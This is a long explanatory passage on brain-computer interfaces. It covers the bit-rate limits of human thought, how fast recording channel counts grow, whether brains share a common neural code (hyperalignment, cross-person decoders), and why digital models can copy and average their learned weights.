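Paradromics, a Texas company that makes a competing implant, has reported a much higher rate in tests on sheep. Its *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second on SONIC, a benchmark the company designed, and describes this as over 20 times faster than Neuralink's first results. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) calls this the highest rate yet reported for a BCI, and puts the rate for electrodes laid on the brain's surface at about 10 bits per second.

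The researchers played rapid sequences of tones to the sheep while the implant recorded from the auditory cortex, which processes sound. A decoder then used the neural activity to guess which tones they had played. They scored the guesses by calculating the mutual information between the played and guessed sequences, which is how much the guesses reduce uncertainty about the real tones. This ranges from zero for random guesses to all the information in the tones for perfect ones.

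Paradromics also measured the delay, since a decoder can often improve its guesses by waiting for more data. The delay was 56 milliseconds at 200 bits per second. With a delay of 11 milliseconds, the system still reached more than 100 bits per second. To show why delay matters, the company added it to a Super Mario game, which became clumsy at 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500.

The "20 times faster" comparison is misleading because the two tests measured different things. Paradromics played sounds to sheep and recorded the response through the implant, which measured how much detail the device could pick up from a patch of cortex. Neuralink's score also depends on a person, who has to notice a target, decide to go there and produce the right command. The same person might well score about ten bits per second with a Paradromics implant.

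SONIC is useful as an engineering test, but Paradromics says it is no substitute for testing with users. The result suggests that electrodes could carry speech at its natural rate with capacity to spare, if the speech areas of the human brain give as clear a signal as a sheep's auditory cortex does for tones.

Information theory makes the difference between the two tests precise. According to *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, a decoder can do better than guessing only if the recorded signal has some mutual information with the person's intention. No later processing can increase this information, by a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality. A person's bit rate therefore can't exceed either the rate at which they form intentions or the rate at which the device picks up information about those intentions. SONIC suggests that the device's limit can be quite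 high, but it can't measure how fast a person forms intentions.

### Do people run at ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister argue that the person's limit is about ten bits per second. To calculate this, they count only the differences in behavior that affect success at the task. When someone copies a manuscript, for example, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key a millisecond later doesn't.

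Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so it helps to look at feats that depend less on muscles. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be a strange coincidence if the hands were the main bottleneck.

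Memory contests give similar numbers. The record for memorizing binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in almost 18 bits per second. Top Tetris players reach about 7. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and quick object recognition at the upper end. Ten is therefore a rough typical value rather than a fixed limit. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates only 3 to 4 bits per second for the narrower ability to select and prioritize information.

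If this is right, Neuralink has misdiagnosed the problem. Musk has said that people need a high-bandwidth interface to be symbiotic with AI because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this claim the "Musk illusion." A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as though they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

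P15's 11.32 bits per second fits the prediction, but it is a weak test because the task involved pointing at targets, which people do at about the same rate by hand. A task without that limit would be a stronger test. In 2024, Musk said that Neuralink would reach perhaps 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and might be at a megabit in five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. The record has roughly tripled in the nearly ten years since BrainGate's 3.7. If someone could sustain even 100 bits per second of their own choices, Zheng and Meister would be wrong about the limit.

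### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate." But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and Andrew Pruszynski argued for a higher number in a 2025 reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second."

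This objection matters a lot for prosthetics. A robotic leg has to make constant small corrections, and its user would not want to choose each one. The objection matters less for joining human thought to a computer, because the signals that keep a person upright have little to do with what they want to say or find out.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, estimates how much information the body's movements carry. He takes 14 major joint groups, allows each ten positions, and updates them ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes 14 × log2(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This calculation assumes that every joint moves independently and unpredictably. But when someone walks, the position of the left knee helps predict the position of the right one, and where both will be a tenth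 of a second later. Shannon's approach to English, which accounted for how predictable each letter is from the ones before it, would give a much lower number.

Angle's other argument is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat, and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires only a one-bit decision, but the player also has to aim, feel the ball and correct the throw. A paralyzed person could play by telling a robot "left" or "right," but would miss everything that makes the game fun. This is a good reason to build high-capacity implants for people who have lost sight or movement, but it doesn't show that a healthy person could make decisions any faster.

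In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) largely agrees with Zheng and Meister but raises the hardest objection to answer. All the measurements come from people using their natural senses and muscles, so the data can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain, and nobody knows how large that stream might be.

Jiang also gives a reason to doubt that an implant could make much use of it. At any moment, the brain is preparing words that the person will never say and actions that they will cancel. A device with enough channels might read many of these and produce far more than ten bits per second about the person, but the person would not have chosen to communicate that information. A decoded word counts as something the person meant to say only if they select or confirm it, which takes time. A decoder can save some of this effort by predicting the next word, as a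 phone does, but someone who has to check many predictions is still limited by their reading speed.

### Ten million bits from the eye

Much more information enters the brain than leaves it. The best-known estimate for the eye comes from "How Much the Eye Tells the Brain," a 2006 paper by Koch and colleagues. They projected moving natural scenes onto guinea pig retinas and recorded spikes from ganglion cells, whose fibers form the optic nerve. They estimated how much information a cell of each type carried, multiplied by the number of such cells, and got about 875,000 bits per second for the whole retina. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, which gives roughly ten million bits per second. Bostrom uses this number in arguing that implants are an unpromising route to superintelligence.

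Zheng and Meister use larger numbers because they estimate the eye's maximum capacity instead of what it normally transmits. A single cone, one of the cells that detect colored light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye could together transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fired 50 spikes per second, at about two bits per spike, the nerve would carry at most 100 million bits per second. The eye therefore discards most of what the cones could signal before anything reaches the brain.

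The brain then discards most of the rest. When someone looks at a page of Chinese, the eye sends the same ten million bits per second whether or not the person can read it, because those bits describe light and dark, edges and movement. Turning them into meaning requires knowledge already in the brain, and even a fluent reader gets only a few dozen bits of text from them each second. Speed readers can reach 700 words per minute, but their comprehension suffers. A researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania said that people can see and read text much faster than they can understand it, and that their muscles could type faster than they can make meaningful decisions.

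Discarding detail is also a large part of understanding. A perfect copy of a photograph keeps every bit but doesn't identify what the photograph shows. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It reduces an image of about 1.2 million bits to roughly ten bits, enough to name one category.

People may absorb much more information than they can report. Zheng and Meister respond to this possibility with an experiment on kittens raised in a room with vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex rewired to suit their surroundings, but an animal that learns to expect angles within a 40-degree range, out of a possible 180, gains only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This calculation covers only one simple statistic. Learning to recognize a few thousand faces must take more, and nobody has measured how much of such learning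 escapes conscious report.

If people learn at no more than about ten bits per second, someone who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes of information.

### When might an implant have a million channels?

Engineers have steadily increased how many neurons they can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number had doubled about every seven years over five decades. Their estimate, drawn from 56 studies, was 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, according to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Stevenson and Kording also predicted that recordings of about 1,000 neurons would be possible within 15 years. Fifteen years later, researchers routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons in animals.

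Growth may have sped up a little. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that Stevenson has since lowered the estimated doubling time to six years, and its own fit to electrical recordings since 1990 gives 5.2 years. Imaging has grown much faster, doubling every 1.6 years. Researchers genetically engineer animals so that their active neurons light up, then film the neurons through a microscope. Some recordings now approach a million neurons, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). But *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) points out that imaging usually sacrifices some timing precision, clarity or depth. It is also hard to see how this kind of imaging could work through a human skull.

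Reaching a million channels, a convenient target for extrapolation, would take just under ten doublings from the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's current implant. The table assumes that growth starts from 1,024 at the end of 2026, that human implants follow the trend for laboratory recordings, and that each channel picks up one neuron on average. The last row uses Neuralink's roadmap, which McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. This means doubling about every eight months.

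| Doubling time | Basis | A million channels by about |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 2100 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 2086 |
| 5.2 years | *NeuroAI for AI Safety* | 2078 |
| 8 months | Neuralink's roadmap | 2033 |

The roadmap is only a plan, while the slower rows describe what laboratories achieved. But those laboratories never had the money that Neuralink and its rivals have raised, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a concerted investment could break the trend. Making a million contacts is probably easier than getting them into a brain, powering them and keeping them there. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) lists heating, wiring and stability among the obstacles to larger recordings. If each channel took 30,000 ten-bit samples per second, as many systems roughly do, a million channels would produce 300 billion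 bits per second. An implant would have to compress this drastically before sending it out, without overheating the surrounding tissue.

Even that would not give the user a million times the bit rate. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second. Neuralink's 1,024 channels could therefore already carry around 10,000 bits per second if each recorded a different neuron and no two neurons carried overlapping information. P15's record is about 900 times lower. The comparison exaggerates how much usable information is lost, because neurons do carry overlapping information and most of what they signal has nothing to do with which target a person wants. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of channels is not the only thing keeping the score near ten bits per second.

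More channels make a decoder more accurate, since it has to find a faint intention in a lot of unrelated activity. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a license plate even though the plate number is only a few characters long. But each added channel helps less than the one before. When Stevenson and Kording used the activity of some neurons to predict the spikes of others, accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number recorded, so each doubling added about the same small amount. Musacchio notes that even this growth should level off once a recording includes most of the relevant neurons.

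The speech implants also hint that speed rises more slowly than the number of electrodes. Neuralink's implant presumably has the usual 1,024 electrodes, four times as many as Harrell's, but it was only one and a half times as fast as his was on prompted sentences. The two participants differ in too many ways for this to prove much.

### The wire or the brain?

For people who can't speak, the connection between brain and machine still limits output. Their implants let them communicate at less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, and there is no sign that their thinking has slowed to match. The gap has already closed for moving a cursor, and better electrodes and decoders should close much of it for speech.

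Healthy people, by contrast, can already speak and type about as fast as they seem able to decide what to express, so the brain is probably the tighter limit. There may be some room for improvement, because the brain can process language faster than the mouth produces it. People can read two or three times faster than they talk. But composing a sentence is harder than following someone else's, so doubling a healthy person's rate of expression would be a good result for an implant. Musk's megabit per second would be tens of thousands of times faster than talking, and nothing measured so far suggests that a person can come up with things to say that quickly.

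A low bit rate can still have a large effect. Zheng and Meister point out that a paralyzed person could direct a robot with the words "sip beer" if the robot could work out the rest. A more capable machine can do more with a few words, and a microphone is enough to receive them.

The limit on input depends on whether a person's senses work. A blind participant recognized 86 traced shapes per minute, which would be less than 7 bits per second even if each shape had been one of 26 equally likely letters. In this case, the connection to the brain is clearly the limit. A sighted person's eyes already deliver ten million bits per second, and the bottleneck is further inside the brain, so an implant that fed more data into the visual cortex would run into the same bottleneck.

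An implant could avoid that bottleneck only by skipping perception and putting knowledge directly into memory. Jiang treats whether facts and concepts can be written this way as a separate, open question, and measurements of bit rate can't answer it. Even a fast enough connection would be of little use for this unless someone knew which synapses to change in that particular brain.

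## Does every brain store knowledge in its own format?

Each brain stores knowledge largely in its own format. The neurons that respond to a particular concept differ from person to person, so copying one person's firing pattern into another person's brain would probably produce nonsense. But the differences are systematic enough that a computer can roughly translate between two people's brain activity after both have watched about an hour of the same films. So far this works for reading brain activity, but nobody has used it to give a person new knowledge.

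### What Bostrom claimed

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for separate formats on pages 46 and 47 of *Superintelligence*. Computers can exchange files because their programs store data in agreed formats, but each brain develops its own representations of higher-level content. The neurons it uses for a concept depend on the person's experiences, genes and chance. Bostrom also thought the meaning of a concept probably lies in the activity and connections of large, overlapping groups of neurons. According to *SRG 4*, another part of the online reading guide to his book, he concluded that downloading from one brain directly to another seems infeasible.

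In Bostrom's view, people get around the problem with language. A speaker breaks a thought into words that both sides interpret in about the same way, and the listener rebuilds the thought from them. He allowed that a machine might do this instead, by reading the sender's neurons and composing a custom pattern for the receiver's, but he guessed that building one would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

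The argument combines several claims that researchers can test separately:

- Different people use different neurons for the same concept.
- A concept or memory involves many neurons and the particular synapses between them, so there is no single item to copy.
- No simple mapping turns one person's patterns into another's.

The evidence for different neurons and for spread-out storage is strong. The claim about mappings is less well supported, at least for the kinds of brain activity researchers can record.

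### How a brain holds a concept

Much of what researchers know about how single neurons relate to concepts comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes deep in the brain. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed these patients pictures of celebrities, landmarks and objects. One neuron responded to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, so its firing depended on who she was rather than on what the picture looked like.

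Each concept probably activates many neurons rather than just one. The electrodes recorded from a tiny sample of the cells in that part of the brain, so the researchers would almost never have found the right cell if there were only one. Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical picture activates two to five million of the region's roughly one billion neurons, and that each neuron responds to perhaps 50 to 150 different things.

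Whether two things activate the same neuron depends partly on what a person has experienced. In 2015, Ison and colleagues showed patients composite pictures of a person at a landmark, such as a relative in front of the Eiffel Tower. Some neurons that had fired only for the relative then began firing for the tower too, in some cases after a single viewing. A patient who had never seen that composite would not be expected to form the same link.

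### Memories in particular synapses

The physical trace of a memory, called an engram, consists of the neurons that were active when the memory formed and the synapses that changed. Chance seems to influence which neurons an animal uses. In 2007, Han and colleagues raised the level of CREB, a protein that makes neurons easier to excite, in a scattered minority of cells in the amygdala, a brain area involved in fear. When the mice learned to fear a sound, the memory was more likely to involve those cells than their neighbors. Cells that happen to be more excitable during an experience are presumably also more likely to be used, so even two identical mice could store the same experience in different places.

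A 2015 experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues traced a skill to particular synapses. Mice practiced balancing on a rotating rod, and the researchers used a light-sensitive protein to label the synapses in the motor cortex that grew during practice. When they shrank those synapses with light, the mice got worse at the task. Shrinking synapses that had grown in the same part of the cortex while the mice learned a different movement did not affect their balance.

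To copy the skill into a second mouse, someone would have to find the equivalent synapses, and there may not be any. This is a problem even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons are so consistent from worm to worm that biologists have named each one. When Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms in 2021, they still found enough differences in wiring to make each brain partly unique. Human neurons don't match up one-to-one between people, and a single neuron in the cortex typically has thousands of synapses.

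### A code that changes within one brain

Even within one brain, the code changes over time. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) followed individual neurons in the smell-processing cortex of mice for about a month while the mice sniffed the same set of odors. On any given day, a decoder could identify the odor from the neurons' activity. But a decoder trained on the first day got steadily worse, and after 32 days it did little better than guessing. Neuroscientists call this gradual change representational drift. Teaching the mice to fear an odor didn't prevent it. Daily exposure to an odor slowed the drift, but it sped up again when the exposure ended.

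Drift can leave part of a neural code intact. In a 2013 study, Ziv and colleagues had mice explore a familiar place while recording from the hippocampus, where many neurons fire only when the animal is at a particular location. The sets of cells active on any two days overlapped by only 15 to 25 percent. But the cells in the overlap kept their preferred locations, which was enough to work out the mouse's position from their activity even several weeks later.

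Some apparent drift may come from the equipment, since an electrode that shifts slightly picks up different cells. Zhang (2026) writes in *NeuroLens* that current tools can't easily distinguish this from real change in the brain. NeuroLens is a program that converts the activity of a changing set of neurons into a common set of coordinates and learns to predict how those coordinates will change. In recordings from mice and humans, it kept decoding more stable over time than earlier methods did. This suggests that software can compensate for a lot of the drift, though it doesn't settle how much of the drift is real change in the brain.

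*Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, by Natraj, Seko and colleagues, reports similar evidence from a human volunteer, who imagined simple movements while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded the activity. The patterns for these movements shifted together from day to day, but the differences between them changed very little. If patterns shift together in this way, a decoder can correct for the shift without relearning each one. It might be possible to correct for the differences between two people in the same way.

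### What different brains have in common

Brains also share much of their layout. In nearly everyone, the strip of cortex that controls movement has an area for the hand between the areas for the arm and the face. The neighboring strip has a similar map for touch, and the visual and auditory areas have maps of the visual field and of pitch. Surgeons rely on this shared layout when deciding where to put an implant.

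The largest recent dataset on this layout comes from Precision Neuroscience (2026), which makes a thin film of electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. On October 8, 2026, the company announced a manuscript describing an atlas of recordings from 70 patients at 12 medical centers, totaling more than 180 hours from 87,342 microelectrodes. The body map has a consistent layout across patients. The film can separate the areas for individual fingers, with boundaries as narrow as 0.8 millimeters.

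Precision compares the atlas to the sequencing of the human genome. The company hopes to combine partial recordings from many people into the equivalent of a whole-brain recording. This makes sense for areas with a standard layout, because one patient's hand area can stand in for another's. It's less clear that this would work for concepts. The electrodes are 0.4 millimeters apart, so each one covers about 12,000 neurons. An atlas at that scale can show where most people's finger area is, but not which neurons hold what a particular person knows about dogs.

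Different people's brains also lay out meaning in partly similar ways. In 2016, Huth and colleagues scanned seven people with fMRI while they listened to more than two hours of stories, then mapped which parts of the cortex responded to words about topics such as people, places and numbers. The maps covered much of the cortex and were broadly similar across people. But all seven were native English speakers with presumably similar upbringings, so the study can't separate the effects of biology from those of shared culture.

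### Translating between two codes

Even where the details differ, one brain's patterns might be a rearranged version of another's. To see how a computer could detect this, suppose that brains A and B have only two neurons each. The table shows each neuron's change from its resting firing rate, in spikes per second, so a negative number means that it fires less than usual.

| Person sees | Brain A | Brain B |
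|---|---|---|
| Dog | (10, 0) | (8, 6) |
| Car | (0, 10) | (−6, 8) |
| Cat | (10, 5) | (5, 10) |

Copying A's cat pattern directly into B would make B's neurons fire at (10, 5). That is much closer to B's pattern for a dog than to its pattern for a cat, so B would probably think of a dog.

Now suppose that a researcher has recorded both brains looking at a dog and a car, but has recorded only A looking at a cat. For the dog, A's first neuron fires at 10 and its second stays at rest, while B's pattern is (8, 6). Each unit of activity in A's first neuron therefore corresponds to (0.8, 0.6) in B. By the same reasoning, the car shows that each unit in A's second neuron corresponds to (−0.6, 0.8). This gives a general formula:

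B₁ = 0.8 A₁ − 0.6 A₂

B₂ = 0.6 A₁ + 0.8 A₂

For A's cat pattern, it gives (8 − 3, 6 + 4), or (5, 10), which is B's pattern for a cat. The researcher has predicted B's response without showing B a cat.

The formula rotates A's patterns about 37 degrees around the resting point. Rotation doesn't change the distances between patterns, so cat and dog are 5 units apart in both brains, and each is much farther from car. Neither neuron in B matches a neuron in A, but both brains preserve the same similarities between concepts.

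Functional alignment is a computed mapping of this kind that makes two brains' activity patterns comparable when both process the same content. It needs many more shared examples in a real brain than in two dimensions, because a rotation has one angle to find in two dimensions but n(n − 1)/2 in n dimensions. That comes to 499,500 angles for 1,000 measurements and about 500 billion for a million neurons.

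### Hyperalignment, step by step

In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues published the best-known method, which they called hyperalignment. They used fMRI to scan 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and analyzed 1,000 voxels from a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces, animals and objects. A voxel is a small cube of tissue, the smallest unit that the scanner measures. The method works as follows:

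1. For each person, make a table with a row for every moment of the film and a column for every voxel. Row 200 then describes the same scene in every table, but column 200 has no particular relation to column 200 in someone else's.
2. Take one person's table as the reference. Rotate a second person's table until it matches the reference as closely as possible, and average the two. Rotate a third person's table to match that average, and continue until everyone is included.
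3. Rotate everyone's original table again to match the group average, because the early participants had only a crude reference to match. The new average defines a common space.
4. Fit each person's table to this common space one last time and save the rotation. It now works as a translation key for that person's brain.
5. Keep only the directions in the common space along which activity varies most. Haxby's group found that 35 were enough.

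Each rotation is the matrix R that minimizes ‖XR − M‖², where X is the person's table and M is the reference. R may only rotate or reflect the patterns, so RᵀR must equal the identity matrix. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives the solution. If XᵀM = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. Restricting R in this way leaves all the distances within one person's data unchanged. A method that could stretch and squeeze the data freely might make almost any two brains look alike.

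The researchers then tested the keys on the half of the film they hadn't used to make them. They compared 18 seconds of one person's brain activity with other people's to identify the scene, and were correct about 71 percent of the time. Lining up the brains by anatomy alone gave 32 percent, and guessing would have given less than 1 percent. The keys also worked for still pictures of faces, animals and objects, where a decoder trained on other people's data did about as well as one trained on the person's own.

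This is good evidence against the idea that each brain has its own private code for what it sees. But Bostrom's argument was about neurons, and a voxel contains several hundred thousand of them, so two people's voxels could respond similarly even if the neurons inside them respond very differently.

Recordings of spikes from animals help answer this objection. In 2023, Safaie and colleagues compared motor cortex activity across monkeys making the same reaching movements, and made a similar comparison across mice. They had recorded different neurons in each animal, so they first reduced each recording to the few combined patterns that accounted for most of the activity. Once aligned, these patterns rose and fell in similar ways across animals of the same species, and a decoder trained on one animal could predict another's movements. The patterns were also similar while the monkeys were planning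 a movement but keeping still. Separately trained AI models also develop partly similar internal structure, so the finding may not be specific to brains.

But the animals had bodies of the same shape and were doing the same task. Nobody has made a comparable recording of what two people know about, say, the French Revolution.

### How much data a new person needs

If every brain had a completely private code, recordings from other people would not help build a decoder for a new person. Early results with language were close to that. In 2023, Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder to reconstruct the gist of stories from fMRI scans. Each participant listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. A decoder trained on other people's scans, with the brains aligned by anatomy, did barely better than chance.

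Two years later, Tang and Huth switched to functional alignment and needed only about an hour of scanning from a new person. That person could simply watch silent films, such as Pixar shorts, that the original participants had also watched, without hearing any language. One test story was about a woman who worked as a waitress in an ice cream parlor and wanted to do something else. The decoder produced a passage about a boring job that involved taking orders, which kept the situation and the attitude but not the original words or the ice cream. The fact that silent films were enough for alignment also suggests that people represent an event in partly the same way whether they see it or hear about it.

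MindEye2, published by Scotti and colleagues in 2024, reconstructs photographs that a person is looking at in an fMRI scanner. It fits a linear mapping from each person's voxels to a shared space of 4,096 dimensions, and the rest of the network is the same for everyone. The researchers trained it on seven people and then adapted it to an eighth. With 40 hours of data from the eighth person, it could pick the photograph they had seen out of 300 about 99 percent of the time. With one hour, it was right 79 percent of the time. In 2025, Beliy and colleagues reported that a successor, Brain-IT, could reconstruct images from one hour of data about as well as earlier systems could from 40.

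These savings depend on the task and the equipment. In June 2026, Meta described Brain2Qwerty v2, which uses MEG to decode sentences while people type them. Its training data came from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours in the machine.

| System | Recording method | What it decodes | Data from the person | Also learned from other people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2023 | fMRI | gist of stories | 16 hours | no |
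| Tang and Huth, 2025 | fMRI | gist of stories | about 1 hour | yes |
| MindEye2, 2024 | fMRI | photographs | 1 hour | yes |
| Brain2Qwerty v2, 2026 | MEG | typed sentences | 10 hours | yes |
| Casey Harrell's speech implant | electrodes in cortex | attempted speech | about 2 hours | no |

After half an hour of training, Harrell's decoder got more than 99 percent of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours, it got about 90 percent right with a 125,000-word vocabulary. With a clear enough signal, a decoder can learn one person's code quickly from scratch, so pooling data from many people saves less time.

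Pooling training data from many brains could still help. Miller, Bouchard and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, trained a network on 2,000 hours of spikes and movements from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which improved decoding on eight further tasks. But they doubted that training larger networks of this kind would be enough to overcome the differences between sets of electrodes. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) is more optimistic, and predicts that pooled training will cut calibration for a new user from hours to minutes within a decade.

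### What Neuralink transferred

Neuralink has more recordings to work with than any previous human trial. In a blog post on October 1, 2026, the company said participants had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours, including more than 9,000 by the first participant, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

Neuralink used these recordings to deal with drift. Chip.pl reports that participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders, usually about ten minutes a day. The company trained an encoder, a network that turns the shifting spikes into a more stable set of numbers for the decoder. The training used no labels for what the person was trying to do at each moment. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the encoder was trained to find lasting regularities in thousands of hours of each participant's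 recordings.

Some users went from ten minutes of calibration a day to ten minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder about 20 months old. So although the recorded activity changes over time, much of its structure lasts a long time, at least in the motor cortex.

Neuralink also tried moving a model from one person to another. It took participant P9's model, froze 99 percent of its weights (the numbers that store what the network has learned) and adjusted the remaining 1 percent for another participant, P2. The adjusted model beat P2's existing decoder. MindEye2 similarly adapts a small part of its network to each person and keeps the rest the same. It would be very surprising if the two participants' motor cortices had unrelated codes.

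The transfer worked under favorable conditions, though. Both people were trying to control a cursor, and motor cortex is one of the brain areas with the most standard layout. The transfer involved a program for interpreting cursor commands that P2 already knew how to produce, and nothing passed from P9's brain to P2's. P2's existing decoder may also have been fairly easy to beat, because it presumably lacked this kind of pretraining.

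Models trained on data from several participants haven't yet improved live use, according to Chip.pl. In a statement quoted by the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), Neuralink lists pooling participants' data as future work, along with calibration from one example or none and an "API for the motor cortex," a standard layer that other software could use. It may be a while before anyone knows how well a decoder can transfer to a typical new user. Hahn (2025) notes that nearly all human reports on the electrode arrays used in most academic trials describe only one or two people.

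### Translation is not learning

All of these methods translate activity about things that both people already know or can already do. In the two-neuron example, suppose that A has seen a quokka, a small Australian marsupial, and B has never heard of one. A's neurons respond to the quokka with (5, −5), which the formula turns into (7, −1) for B. A perfect device could produce exactly that pattern in B's brain, but B would have no name for it, no idea what quokkas eat and no memory of seeing one. A's brain holds this knowledge in the synapses that link the pattern to all of these things, and the formula leaves those synapses out.

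People also differ in what they know about familiar things. Marti and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar various animals were, and estimated from the answers that even a common noun has at least 10 to 30 distinct meanings across the population. A mapping that uses one meaning of "penguin" for everyone will blur these differences, which may be just what one person would want to learn from another.

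Researchers have used functional alignment almost entirely for reading brain activity. The teams testing memory implants in the hippocampus worked out their stimulation patterns from each patient's own recordings. A few experiments have sent signals from one brain to another, but the signals were very simple, such as a choice between two options.

Stimulation can leave lasting connections between neurons. In 2016, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues used light to make a chosen group of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex fire together repeatedly. The group had no known meaning to the mouse, but its neurons kept firing together on later days, and stimulating a single one could sometimes set off the rest.

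In 2019, Vetere and colleagues gave mice a memory of something that had never happened to them. Mice have a type of smell receptor that responds to a sweet-smelling chemical called acetophenone, and the fibers from these receptors meet at nearly the same spot in every mouse's brain. The researchers activated that spot with light while stimulating a pathway that carries unpleasant signals. When the mice later encountered the real smell, they avoided it.

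This is the best evidence that a device could write a new memory, but it comes from a case where brains do have a standard format. The researchers knew where to aim because the location is nearly the same in every mouse. No such shared location is known for facts about quokkas or the French Revolution. The researchers made certain neurons fire at the same time, and each mouse's brain then changed its own synapses, as it does in ordinary learning. A device that taught people this way would bypass their eyes and ears, but they would still have to learn, and nobody knows whether that would be faster than reading.

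## Why can digital systems copy knowledge to one another?

Digital systems can copy knowledge because everything a model has learned is stored as numbers that work the same way on any suitable machine. Copies of one model can also pool what they learn from different data, which people cannot do. This only works between copies, because separately trained models develop their own internal codes, much as brains do. Researchers disagree about how similar those codes are.

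### Immortal and mortal computation

The best-known account of this difference comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) calls a digital model immortal because exactly the same model can run on different machines. If a fire destroys the computer, an engineer can load the saved weights onto another one.

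Digital systems can copy knowledge to one another because small physical differences between their chips don't affect the result of a computation. No two transistors are exactly alike, but a circuit treats any voltage above a threshold as a 1 and any voltage below it as a 0. This consistency requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

Mortal computation gives up this reliability to save energy. A neuron can multiply two quantities physically, because voltage times conductance gives a flow of charge. A digital chip needs roughly 256 times as many bit operations for each multiplication, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of a lecture Hinton gave in January 2026. But an analog device of this kind would learn to exploit the peculiarities of its own parts, so its weights would be useless in any other device, and its knowledge would be lost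 when the hardware failed.

Hinton thinks that the knowledge in a brain is tied to that brain's hardware. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain would do him no good, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. *Mortal Computation* (2023) defines a mortal computer as one whose software has no meaning without the hardware that runs it.

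The argument shows that connection strengths alone are not enough. It doesn't rule out copying a brain, because whole brain emulation is meant to record how each neuron behaves as well as how it connects. But that would produce a digital copy of the entire person and would not put one person's knowledge into another person's head.

### Copying weights and averaging updates

Copying a network's weights is the simplest way to share its knowledge. The new copy gets everything, including the mistakes. It is hard to copy only part of this knowledge, such as French tax law, because each weight usually contributes to many abilities.

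Copies can also learn from different data and combine the results. They start with the same weights, and each calculates which changes to them would improve its results on its own batch of examples. The system averages these changes and applies the average to every copy. Suppose one weight is 2.4, and three copies calculate changes of +0.10, +0.04 and −0.02. The average is +0.04, so the weight becomes 2.44 in all three.

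In general, with K copies, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here g₁ is how steeply the first copy's error rises as the weight increases, g₂ is the same for the second copy, and so on. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. The slope of an average error equals the average of the slopes, so dividing the batches among the copies gives exactly the update that a single model would have made from all K batches.

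Google was training networks this way more than a decade ago. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image-recognition model that the company trained for about six months on 100 million labeled images. Many replicas of the model processed different batches and sent their proposed changes to a central server, which sent back updated weights.

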